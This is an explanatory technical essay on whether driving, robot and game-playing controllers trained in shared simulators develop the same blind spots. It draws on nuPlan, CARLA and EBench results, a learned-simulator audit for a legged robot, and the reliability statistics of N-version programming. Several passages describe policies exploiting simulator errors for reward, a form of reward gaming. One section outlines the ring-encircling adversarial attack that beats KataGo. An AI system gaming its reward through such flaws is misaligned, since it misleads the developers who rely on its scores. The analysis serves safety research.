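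The evidence that training finds such pairs comes from experiments, mostly with learned simulators, which are neural networks trained to predict what happens next. *World Models* (2018) compares the problem to video game players discovering a trick for collecting unlimited lives. A policy trained inside a learned simulator tends to reach situations unlike those in the simulator's training data, where the simulator's predictions are wrong, and some of those errors make the policy look better than it is. *World Models* made such errors harder to exploit by using a simulator that predicted a range of possible outcomes instead of a single one. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes exploitation as typical of policies trained this way, and proposes to control it by tracking how uncertain the learned simulator is. A hand-written formula like IDM has no such uncertainty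 to track, because it gives a single answer for every situation, including those its designers never considered.

### Situations that the simulator never produces

Model exploitation pulls the policy towards the simulator's errors. A policy can also fail because the simulator left something out, and the reward doesn't cause that kind of failure. The situation never came up in training, so the policy's action there depends on how its neural network happens to generalize from other situations. The driving policy that never encountered an ambulance in training fails in this way.

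Simulated traffic leaves out some common behaviour. When Peng and colleagues compared nuPlan's IDM cars with learned drivers in the same scenes, the learned drivers changed lanes, cut in and adjusted their turning paths to avoid a conflict, and the IDM cars did none of these. A policy trained only among IDM cars may learn that a long gap ahead stays open, when on a busy motorway another driver will move into it. Karnchanachari and colleagues had pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements, so a policy trained in nuPlan would also not learn that people hesitate or step back when a car edges forward.

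IDM's drivers are also too regular. Zhou and colleagues list the absence of reaction times, errors in judging distance, and variation between drivers among the model's limitations. A developer can give each simulated driver different settings, and the merging experiment with randomized traffic suggests that this helps. The researchers in that experiment trained a policy for 200,000 steps in each of three kinds of traffic: rule-based, rule-based with randomized drivers, and a more detailed "high-fidelity" simulation. They then tested each policy over 1,000 merges. The policies trained in the other two kinds of traffic did poorly among the randomized drivers. Only the policy trained among randomized drivers succeeded in more than 90% of merges in all three (*Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization*).

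So variety helped more than detail in that experiment, but all three kinds of test traffic were simulated, and a success rate just above 90% would be far too low on a real ramp. The test also favoured randomized training, because the randomized drivers were the hard part of it.

More ordinary changes can also make a policy perform worse. *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging* (2020) tested policies in traffic of a different density or speed from the traffic they were trained in, and their performance deteriorated significantly. Combining the learned policy with a conventional planner, which works out a safe course by predicting how the surrounding cars will move, greatly reduced the crash rate but did not eliminate crashes in every kind of unfamiliar traffic.

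However, a policy can keep working when the model of the other drivers changes. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports on a merging policy trained in traffic where the other cars also followed learned policies. When the researchers replaced those cars with IDM drivers, the policy still completed every merge without a collision, although it kept a smaller distance from the other cars. But this was an easy test because IDM drivers brake to avoid a collision whenever they physically can. Developers would learn far more from testing whether a policy trained with obliging simulated drivers can handle slow and distracted ones.

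### Tests that contain the same error

Both kinds of failure matter because testing can miss them. A developer who tests the merging policy in the simulator that trained it will see it merge into 12 m gaps hundreds of times without a collision, and more test runs would only strengthen the false conclusion that the policy is safe. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues consider IDM, and any other car-following model built to be collision-free, unsuitable for evaluating driving safety. IDM always brakes in time, which makes it attractive as the basis of a driver-assistance system but unsuitable for simulating drivers who sometimes brake too late.

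The training record doesn't reveal such an error either. In the experiment with three kinds of traffic, the three policies learned at almost the same speed and reached almost the same final reward. Their differences appeared only when each policy was tested in traffic it hadn't been trained on.

Public benchmarks often don't provide that outside traffic. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), most of them are limited to a single reactive traffic model. The paper's benchmark adds learned drivers in aggressive, normal and cautious versions, plus a mixture of the three. Planners are usually trained or tuned against IDM cars and then scored against IDM cars. How they perform when the traffic changes is relevant to whether planners from separate developers learn the same mistake.

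A test that shares the error can still catch the failure if it measures more than collisions. nuPlan's closed-loop score includes time to collision, the time left before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For a follower 12 m back and closing at 10 m/s, it is 1.2 s at the moment of the merge. This is the same whether the follower reacts instantly or a second later, so a strict enough threshold would flag the manoeuvre even though every simulated driver brakes in time. The test needs to apply the threshold to cars behind as well as ahead, which a developer worried mainly about hitting the car in front might not do.

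Some flaws are simple to correct once somebody has pointed them out, but a flaw that nobody has described is much harder to test for. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* adds a fixed delay between the formula's output and the simulated car, using a few lines of code that store commands and release them later. Developers can also use data from real roads to correct a simulator. IDM's missing reaction time has been public knowledge for as long as the model has, yet the default version still lacks one.

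### A walking robot and a recording without falls

The clearest published case of all three problems in one system is a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. It involves no other drivers or agents, but the error enters the policy in the same way. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a learned simulator called the Robotic World Model. Fifty times per simulated second, the simulator predicts the robot's next state from its recent movements and joint commands, then bases its next prediction on that one. A policy can learn to walk entirely inside it.

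The simulator's developers had released one recording, 200 seconds of walking in ten episodes. The robot trots on flat ground throughout and never falls. Singh rebuilt the simulator's code, checked that it matched the original exactly, trained new copies of the simulator on this recording, and trained walking policies inside them. He then ran the policies in a separate physics model of the robot that he had built by hand. To check the physics model, he ran the developers' own walking policy in it, and the robot fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

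Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell all 80 times. In those simulators, at most one of 512 episodes had ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave these simulators the true movements leading up to a real fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 s in at most 12% of cases. The recording contained no falls, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no examples to learn from.

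The three policies that always fell had earned 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in their own simulators. A policy trained in the developers' released version of the simulator earned 2.07 and fell in 10% of episodes. A developer who chose by simulated score would have picked a policy that could not walk.

The missing falls explain only part of the difference, because the released simulator also failed to predict any of the eight falls of its own policy that Singh checked. The bigger difference was how far the policies strayed from the recorded data. The failed policies strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far as the developers' policy did, while the policy from the released simulator strayed only 1.9 times as far. As with the tight merge, the simulator had the gap in both cases, and the gap did the most damage to policies that moved into it.

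More data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million steps in his physics model, including heavy noise, random motion and the movements of the earlier, failing policies. One simulator trained for longer on this data predicted the physics more accurately than the released version at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. When he ran the developers' policy inside it, the policy fell in 39% of episodes, though it walks in the physics model. A policy trained in the 6-million-step simulator learned to end each episode almost immediately, because training penalized it wherever the simulator's five predictions disagreed, and those penalties outweighed any reward it could earn by walking. Singh attributes part of this to his own mistakes in scaling the data and to too little training, so the result is weak evidence against large datasets in general.

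Disagreement between predictions is the standard defence against model exploitation in learned simulators. The audit found that, in the released simulator, the spread between the five predictions ranked the forecasts well from better to worse but greatly underestimated their error. At 100 steps ahead, only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation, whereas a well-calibrated estimate would cover 68%.

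The usual accuracy tests were misleading too. Removing 30% of a simulator's weights left it with 90% of its predictive skill one step ahead but only 39% two seconds ahead, which is how far the policy's training runs. Singh also made 18 copies of the released simulator and briefly trained each on data from his physics model. All 18 predicted better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Running the developers' policy inside each simulator was a better guide to which ones would produce walking policies, though this test may only have measured how far each copy had drifted from the original.

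The audit is limited evidence about robots. It covers one machine and one gait, it uses another simulator in place of the real world, and no independent group has reproduced it. Singh trained on 0.13% as much data as the original developers report using, and his policies stopped learning after 500 updates, when even the best still fell often.

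## Do independently trained controllers learn the same mistake?

A flaw in a shared simulator can affect one team's controller but not another's, because each team chooses its own sensors, rewards and networks. A direct test would give many teams the same simulator and many others different ones, then count how often pairs of finished controllers fail in the same real situations. That would be expensive, and the published evidence is less direct. In some studies, separate systems develop the same weakness from similar training, while in others, systems trained on the same data fail in different situations.

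### A planner built from the same formula as its traffic

PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes how it works. At each step it assumes that the surrounding vehicles will hold their current velocity for four seconds. It uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to generate 15 candidate plans with different target speeds, scores each for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and follows the one with the highest score. It cannot change lanes.

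nuPlan's simulated traffic also follows lane centres and sets its speed with IDM, so planner and traffic have the same omission: neither responds to a car in the next lane. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, found the clearest case of this with nuPlan's simplest planner, which is plain IDM. When that planner drives among IDM cars, neither side notices the other until one of them appears in the other's lane, and the result is collisions and sudden braking. Replacing the traffic with SMART, the model trained on human driving, raised the same planner's score by up to 12% in some types of scenario. Here the shared omission made the planner look worse than it was.

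The more worrying possibility is that the shared formula makes planners look better. Karnchanachari and colleagues built nuPlan's closed-loop score as a weighted average in which progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, speed-limit compliance 4 and comfort 2. Serious faults, such as causing a collision or leaving the road, multiply that average by zero or a half. According to Hagedorn and colleagues, IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early. Both habits help a planner on progress and time to collision, the two terms with the most weight.

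Peng and colleagues tested for this in nuPlan-R by using a learned model to control the vehicles that interact most with the tested car. They ran eight planners on two sets of scenes, once with IDM traffic and once with the new traffic. On the randomly chosen set, the planners ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic. PDM-Closed came first, and its score fell only from 91.6 to 90.6. On the hard set, PDM-Closed dropped from second place to fourth. Diffusion Planner rose from third to first and PlanTF from fifth to second, and both of these planners learned from recorded human driving.

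That result suggests a shared weakness, because the three planners that use IDM internally all did worse. But when Hagedorn and colleagues ran 13 planners with SMART traffic on the same hard set, the learned planners did not do better.

| Planner on the hard set | Peng: IDM traffic | Peng: learned traffic | Hagedorn: IDM traffic | Hagedorn: learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner (rules) | 62.3 | 57.5 | 62 | 55 |
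| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76.1 | 67.4 | 76 | 72 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60.3 | 73.4 | 59 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68.8 | 75.7 | 68 | 63 |
| Human driver's recorded route | 68.8 | 85.9 | 69 | 64 |

The two teams' IDM scores all agree to within about a point, so their tests were nearly identical until they changed the traffic. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much of the traffic each team replaced. Peng and colleagues let all but the most relevant vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so a scene stays close to the original drive. The human's recorded route scored 94.3 in their traffic on the random set, close to the 94 that Hagedorn and colleagues report for it in fully replayed traffic on a similar set. Planners that learned by imitating such drives therefore face familiar scenes. SMART moves the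 simulated vehicles itself, and the human route scores lower in that traffic than among IDM cars.

The hard set is biased against PDM-Closed. Hagedorn and colleagues explain that its designers ran that planner on 100 scenes of each type and kept the 20 in which it scored lowest. The set is therefore poorly suited to ranking PDM-Closed against other planners, and planners that reuse PDM-Closed's code are probably disadvantaged too. PDM-Hybrid uses the same rules to refine a learned forecast, and the learned planner PLUTO can use PDM-Closed's scoring step, as *CaRL* notes. When such planners fail together, the cause may be shared code rather than the simulator.

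A sharper test compares planners trained among IDM cars with planners that never met them in training. CaRL's planner is the only one of the 13 that learned by reinforcement learning in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator, where it trained on 500 million samples among IDM cars. If this training had taught it to rely on IDM's cooperative driving, it should have lost more than the others when SMART replaced IDM. It lost 3 points on both the general set and the hard set. The imitation-trained planners lost an average of 5.2 and 2.8 points respectively, and the rule-based ones 2.0 and 4.5. CaRL's planner finished first on both sets. These averages give no sign that it had learned to exploit IDM more than the other planners had.

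Scores dropped much more on crowded roads. Hagedorn and colleagues also ran lane-change scenes from interPlan, a benchmark that adds vehicles to real scenes. In the densest traffic, replacing IDM cars with SMART cars lowered the score of CaRL's planner from 66 to 29. Three planners that learned from recordings fell further: DTPP from 73 to 24, and both GC-PGP and PlanCNN from 61 to 0. Their larger drops make it doubtful that CaRL's drop reflects sensitivity to the traffic it trained in, as Hagedorn and colleagues interpret it. PDM-Closed fell only from 62 to 46, probably because it cannot change lanes and so never tries to force its way into a gap.

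The two zeros are the best evidence from nuPlan of a shared failure. An average of zero means that GC-PGP and PlanCNN each scored zero in all ten dense scenes, after equally reassuring scores among IDM cars. One traffic model therefore gave false confidence in two separately developed planners. But the sample is tiny, and Hagedorn and colleagues judge that many of these lane changes were infeasible, so any planner that attempted them might have failed.

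For the larger sets, neither team reports how often two planners failed in the same scene. Two planners that each lose five points may have lost them in the same twenty scenes or in entirely different ones, and only losses in the same scenes are a shared blind spot.

### Practice against copies of oneself

Self-play removes the need for a hand-written traffic model, but policies trained this way still depend on a particular kind of traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports on two driving policies trained by self-play for up to 100 billion agent steps. One had a simple reward for reaching its goal without colliding or leaving the road. The other had a more complex reward that included terms for comfort and staying aligned with the lane. The researchers tested the policies on 1,000 scenes from the Waymo recordings, which they had selected for crossing paths, close encounters and dense traffic.

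The policy with the simple reward almost never caused a collision when the other cars drove as it did. Among IDM cars, it caused about ten times as many collisions, and much more training brought no steady improvement. The policy with the complex reward showed the same pattern with an even wider gap. Both policies had learned to drive as if other cars would respond as they themselves would, so they caused more collisions even among IDM cars, which are hardly hostile. The self-play drivers that Cornelisse and colleagues published for others to download carry the same risk.

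This failure looks more distinctive in the collision rate than in the overall score. The benchmark's score is zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal, and otherwise depends on comfort and how well the car keeps to its lane. The table shows four planners' scores in the interactive scenes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Planner | IDM traffic | Self-play traffic | SMART traffic | Replayed traffic |
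|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 12.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 24.0 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| Self-play policy | 46.7 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| SMART, used as a planner | 27.7 | 33.3 | 36.2 | 37.7 |

The self-play policy loses 12.8 points when IDM cars replace the self-play cars around it. The other three planners, which never trained in self-play traffic, also lose between 5 and 6 points, so part of the drop occurs because self-play traffic is easier for every planner. Relative to its starting score, the self-play policy loses 22%, and the others lose between 17% and 27%. The safer interpretation is that self-play left the policy with a specific weakness in avoiding collisions, which the combined score partly hides.

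The table also suggests that learned planners do best in traffic like the traffic they learned from. The self-play policy gets its highest score among self-play cars. SMART, which learned from recorded human driving, gets its highest score among replayed human drivers and its next highest among its own copies. The two rule-based planners don't get their highest scores in IDM traffic, even though both contain the IDM formula. The traffic a policy trained with seems to affect its performance more than sharing a formula with the simulator does.

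Both self-play policies came from one research group, one simulator and similar networks, so they are poor stand-ins for controllers from rival companies. The board game Go provides more independent examples. It also isolates the cause better, because a program can simulate the rules exactly, with no physics or sensor model to get wrong. Only the training opponent can be unrepresentative, and the strongest programs learn by playing against themselves.

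In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, without playing Go well. Its most successful method gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the threat until it can no longer save the stones.

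The attackers then tried the same program, with no further training, against two others that separate teams had built by self-play. It won about 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are far below its 97% against KataGo, so most of the attack's power came from being tuned to KataGo. They are still far too high for chance, since a weak player should essentially never beat a superhuman program. Human experts could also learn the method and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help, which suggests that the weakness is broader than one attacker's exact moves.

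*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the attacks that were already known, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring. Since changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, it is probably not specific to one network design.

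A plausible explanation is that strong players never try the ring, because it is a bad plan against a competent opponent. Practice games between copies of a strong program therefore contain few examples of it, and this gap can appear in each team's games without the teams sharing opponents or code. A survey of which simulators researchers use would list these programs as having separate training opponents. The programs also combine a neural network with look-ahead search in broadly the same way, so self-play may not be the whole cause.

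### A habit that many CARLA systems picked up

End-to-end driving systems use a single trained network to turn camera and laser-scanner data into a planned path or steering commands. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger examined the leading systems in the CARLA simulator and found two biases in nearly all of them.

The first concerns navigation. CARLA gives the car a sparse series of target points along the route, all in the middle of the correct lane. A car that has drifted sideways can therefore recover by steering towards the next point, without using its cameras to work out where the lane is. This works very well when the next point is nearby on a straight road, but if the point lies beyond a bend, steering towards it makes the car cut the corner.

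The second habit is slowing down when the training data could support either stopping or driving on. Many systems predict a series of future positions for the car, and in these cases the network predicts positions somewhere in between. The resulting caution happens to be useful in the simulator, although it doesn't come from any reasoning about safety.

Different research groups had built these systems with different architectures, and each group credited its progress to some other feature of its design. This case is therefore closer to the merging car than anything on nuPlan is. The simulator supplied a cue that was more reliable than its real counterpart, and because the cue helped any system that used it, systems repeatedly learned to rely on it in training. A company whose navigation system put its route markers in slightly the wrong place would discover this reliance when its cars were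 on the road.

The groups were not fully independent, however. They trained by imitation on demonstrations from automated experts in CARLA, and research groups in this field often start from each other's code. The shared element was also the format of the route, not the behaviour of other drivers, so this case supports the general claim about simulators more than the specific one about models of other agents. Jaeger and colleagues proposed alternatives to both habits, and the system they built with those alternatives ranked first on two CARLA benchmarks, 11 points ahead of the best earlier system on one.

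### Equal scores and different weaknesses

The main reason to doubt that independently trained controllers will learn the same mistake is that a training procedure can usually return many different models that do equally well on the ordinary test data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such a procedure underspecified.

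"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports experiments that trained the same model repeatedly and changed only the random seed, which determines details such as the network's starting values. In one experiment, 50 copies of an image classifier reached nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images with altered contrast or other distortions. In another, models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina performed alike on familiar cameras but differently on a type of camera missing from the training data. The paper reports similar effects in language processing and in predictions from medical records.

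If models that one team built with the same dataset and design can differ this much, models from separate companies should differ more. Two policies for the merging car could therefore score equally in the same simulator but behave quite differently in a situation it never produced. For example, only one might brake for an unfamiliar vehicle, and no amount of testing in the simulator would have revealed the difference.

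Underspecification, however, only describes behaviour that the training signal neither rewards nor penalises. When the simulator rewards a particular mistake, controllers trained from different starting values are likely to learn it. Although the image classifiers' performance varied, they also had a weakness in common, because their average performance was lower on distorted images.

#### Two robot systems on the same 510 episodes

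The most direct count of joint failures comes from tests on EBench, a simulated benchmark in which a two-armed mobile robot attempts 26 tasks, such as placing a teacup on a saucer or tightening a nut. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built around OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The agent could move the robot itself or temporarily hand control to a policy trained on robot demonstrations. They ran all 510 test episodes with each of two such policies, π0.5 and InternW0-Δ.

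The two systems used the same agent, the same instructions and the same worked example for each task. Both policies had learned from EBench's 6,600 demonstrations and were tested on identical scenes. If shared components were enough to produce shared failures, the two systems should have failed in the same episodes.

The two controllers' failures overlapped no more than task difficulty would predict, so the overlap gives no evidence of a shared blind spot. Over 510 episodes, the agent failed 241 with π0.5 and 226 with InternW0-Δ, and 164 of those failures coincided. If the failures had been independent across all episodes, about 107 would have coincided (241 × 226 / 510). But some tasks are much harder than others, and Yao and colleagues calculated that 168 would coincide if the systems failed independently within each task.

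The systems also tended to fail in different ways. The same kind of incident decided both runs in only 58 of the 164 joint failures. Most often, the robot lost hold of an object. With π0.5, this usually happened while the agent itself was lifting or carrying something, and with InternW0-Δ it usually happened while the policy was in control.

The contrast is even clearer when the two policies run without the agent. They learned from the same demonstrations but had almost opposite weaknesses. On a task that involves taking an apple from a shelf, π0.5 succeeded in 75% of episodes and InternW0-Δ in 15%. On a shopping task, π0.5 never succeeded and InternW0-Δ succeeded in 60% of episodes.

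The experiment offers limited reassurance. With 15 or 20 episodes per task, it could miss a modest tendency for the policies to fail in the same scenes. It also ran entirely in the kind of simulation the policies were trained for, so it could not detect failures caused by simulator errors that matter only on a real robot.

The third limit is that the adjustment, by comparing within tasks, removes any shared error that spoils a whole task. On the four tasks that need the most precision, such as fitting a peg in a hole, both systems failed in 65 of 80 episodes. Yao and colleagues attribute these failures to fine contact that the agent and both policies handle badly. They may be right, because the best of the eight trained policies they compared succeeded only 32.5% of the time on these tasks. But a common fault in how the demonstrations fit pegs would produce the same numbers and would be counted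 as task difficulty. Separating the two is a problem for the statistics of testing.

EBench also contains a small example of a shared gap in the training data. The training tasks include placing a bookmark on a book and putting a pen in a holder or on a ruler, but never placing a pen on a book. Yao and colleagues tested placing a bookmark and then a pen on the same open book. π0.5 and OpenWAM-α, the strongest of the eight trained policies, each failed all ten attempts. They tended to place the bookmark and stop, or to reach for the pen at the wrong time. The agent, which controlled the robot directly and had no worked example, succeeded in all ten attempts.

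So the task was feasible, and two separately designed policies failed it completely after learning from the same demonstrations. This is only one task with ten attempts per system. The demonstrations may also matter less than the method, since the agent's underlying language model is much better at following instructions. Still, the result shows that different designs do not guarantee different failures. Across the standard tasks, all eight trained policies had their lowest success rate when the objects, backgrounds and wording all changed at once. The agent had no such dip, although a condition that combines every change should be the hardest for most systems.

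### When a common error is likely

Suppose a simulator contains a flaw that a policy could exploit, and each team's training finds it with probability *q*. If two teams train independently, both will rely on the flaw with probability *q*². That is 81% when *q* = 0.9 but 4% when *q* = 0.2, in which case a team that has the error will usually be the only one of the two that does. The evidence suggests that several things raise *q*.

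The first is strong optimisation, because a policy that tries a manoeuvre millions of times and keeps whatever scores best has far more chances to find a flaw than one that copies recorded drivers. In the Go attack, KataGo's weakness had been present through years of ordinary play, and an attacker trained to beat KataGo used it to win more than 97% of games. Still, heavy training does not always lead to dependence on the simulator. CaRL's planner trained heavily among IDM cars, yet its performance fell no more than its rivals' when the traffic changed. Its reward may have left little to gain from exploiting the IDM cars' courteous driving.

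Rewards therefore matter too, and they are more alike than you would expect from the variety of designs. Teams that want a good nuPlan result all have reason to aim for the same score, which gives heavy weight to progress and time to collision. PDM-Closed also chooses each plan by scoring it on similar terms. Two companies with private rewards might differ more, but any company that builds a car for sale wants it to make progress, avoid collisions and ride smoothly. If their rewards differ in a way relevant to the flaw, such as when only one penalizes making the car behind brake hard, one company's controller will learn the error and the other's won't.

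Exploiting the flaw also has to help any policy, whatever its sensors and network. The tight merge meets that condition because a simulated follower with no reaction time will stop in time whichever policy is merging. CARLA's target points met it too, because they sat in the middle of the lane for every system that read them. An attack tuned to KataGo's responses did not, and it lost most of its effectiveness against other programs. Other networks will usually not learn a trick that depends on how one network misreads a scene.

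Training doesn't reward errors of omission, so a different rule determines whether controllers share them. The driving policy that had never encountered an ambulance drives on as normal when it meets one, and any other policy trained without ambulances would do the same, because that is what they all do most of the time. Separately trained systems with the same omission fail in the same way when their ordinary behaviour is wrong for the situation. They are more likely to differ when the right response is one of several that a network might produce by accident, as with a strangely lit image.

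Two companies meet all the conditions for learning the tight merge if they both train by trial and error among IDM followers and reward prompt merging. Companies that imitate recorded drivers are much less likely to learn it, because few humans merge that way. Their shared weakness would be in conditions the recordings leave out, such as night and heavy rain, which are missing from nuPlan.

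## How much worse is it when systems fail together?

If two controllers each cause one crash a year, the expected total is two a year whether or not they have the same weakness. But a shared weakness changes how often a backup fails along with the system it protects, and how bad the worst day gets. Software engineers worked out much of the mathematics in the 1980s, when aircraft makers and railways had begun to run separately written programs side by side so that one could catch another's mistakes.

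### The difficulty function

When a very large number of teams build the same kind of system by the same process, the fraction of the finished systems that fail in situation *x* is the difficulty function θ(*x*). Eckhardt and Lee (1985) introduced it as "intensity" in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that it depends on the process as well as the situation. For the merging car, the process includes the simulator. A merge 12 m ahead of a fast car might have θ = 0.9 for teams that train among Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) cars and reward prompt merging, and θ close to 0 for teams whose simulated drivers take a second to react.

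Let *p* be the chance that one such system fails in a situation drawn at random from those it will meet. This is the average of θ, written E[θ]. Now suppose that two teams work without any contact. In a particular situation *x*, each team's system fails with probability θ(*x*), and one failure reveals nothing further about the other system, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². The chance that both fail in a random situation is the average of that square:

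$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The second step just rearranges the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])².

If failures were independent, both systems would fail with probability *p*². Because a variance is never negative, two systems from the same process fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every situation is equally difficult. This happens even if the teams don't copy each other. When one system fails, the situation is probably a hard one, which makes the other system more likely to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

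The effect is far larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Suppose each system fails 10% of the time in the same 1% of situations and never elsewhere. Then *p* = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and both fail with probability 0.1² × 0.01 = 0.0001. That is a hundred times the probability of 0.000001 expected if their failures were independent.

| θ in the hard situations | Share of situations that are hard | One system fails | Both fail | Compared with independence | Chance that the second fails if the first does |
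|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.001 | 0.000001 | Equal | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 100 times | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 | 0.0081 | 100 times | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.0009 | 0.00081 | 1,000 times | 90% |

The multiple in the fifth column depends only on how rare the hard situations are, so it is the same for the second and third rows, even though the second system usually survives in one and almost always fails in the other. The last column better shows whether a second system offers any protection.

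### When the processes differ

Two companies rarely use exactly the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to systems from two processes, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The same reasoning gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A\theta_B] = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

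The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, negative if they tend to be easy for B, and zero if there is neither tendency. When it is negative, A and B fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two simulators each have a flaw that affects 1% of situations and makes a system fail 10% of the time there. If two companies use the same simulator, their systems fail together with probability 0.0001. If they use different simulators and the flaws never overlap, their systems never fail together. More realistically, a tenth of the hard situations are hard for everyone, because the ramp is short or the sun is low. Joint failure then has probability 0.00001, which is ten times the value for independent failures (0.000001) and a tenth of the value for a shared simulator.

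The added risk of joint failure from sharing is therefore the difference between the last two figures. When the failure rates are equal, this difference is the variance minus the covariance, here 0.00009.

Using a different process doesn't help if it is much worse. If company B's crude simulator produced a controller that failed in a random 20% of situations, the covariance would be zero, but the probability of joint failure would be 0.0002, twice the value for a good shared simulator. Littlewood and colleagues likewise warn against choosing development methods only because they differ. They also doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller found a negative covariance in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the covariance was positive in the best-known experiment with ordinary programs.

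### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program from one specification, without discussing their work with each other. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out common faults. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

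Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight did. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures, gives 127 as the number of inputs on which at least two programs would be expected to fail if failures were independent. The common faults that Knight and Leveson identified all involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching does not explain the excess.

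The faults show that the same mistake need not produce the same failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does with limited precision. This made each of their programs fail on between 71 and 206 inputs, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. Other programmers forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. That mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which it made another fail. The failures of two driving policies that learned to trust the car behind to yield could overlap as little as in the first case or as much as in the second, depending on the gaps and speeds at which each policy takes the risk.

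Letting three programs vote still reduced failures. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three, about a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average for groups would have been about 0.000001. Reliability also varied widely between groups. According to Littlewood and colleagues, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

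#### The objections

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of running several program versions, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process, and that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. A group led by NASA, which included Kelly, gave a more persuasive answer. It ran 20 programs from a more disciplined process on 921,000 inputs and also found that they did not fail independently.

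The critics also cited their own experiment, in which they removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair. But a vote can go wrong whenever programs fail on the same inputs, even if their faults differ. Knight and Leveson had found such shared failures caused by faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the code.

A third dispute was over what counts as failing together. If two programs give different wrong answers, the voting software can detect the disagreement, so Joseph argued that only matching errors should count. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too. Either side could be right, depending on whether the machine can do something safe when its programs disagree.

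The independence assumption fails despite these objections, but the experiment is limited evidence about simulators. The students shared a specification, not a simulator, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. More importantly, the statistical test assumed that any one program is equally likely to fail on every input. The difficulty function implies that this is false even for teams with nothing in common but the problem. The experiment therefore shows that programs written by separate teams can still fail together, but not how much a common tool adds to the correlation.

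#### Repeating the experiment with software agents

AI coding agents make it easy to deliberately vary how programs are written. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests, and the researchers ran those on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

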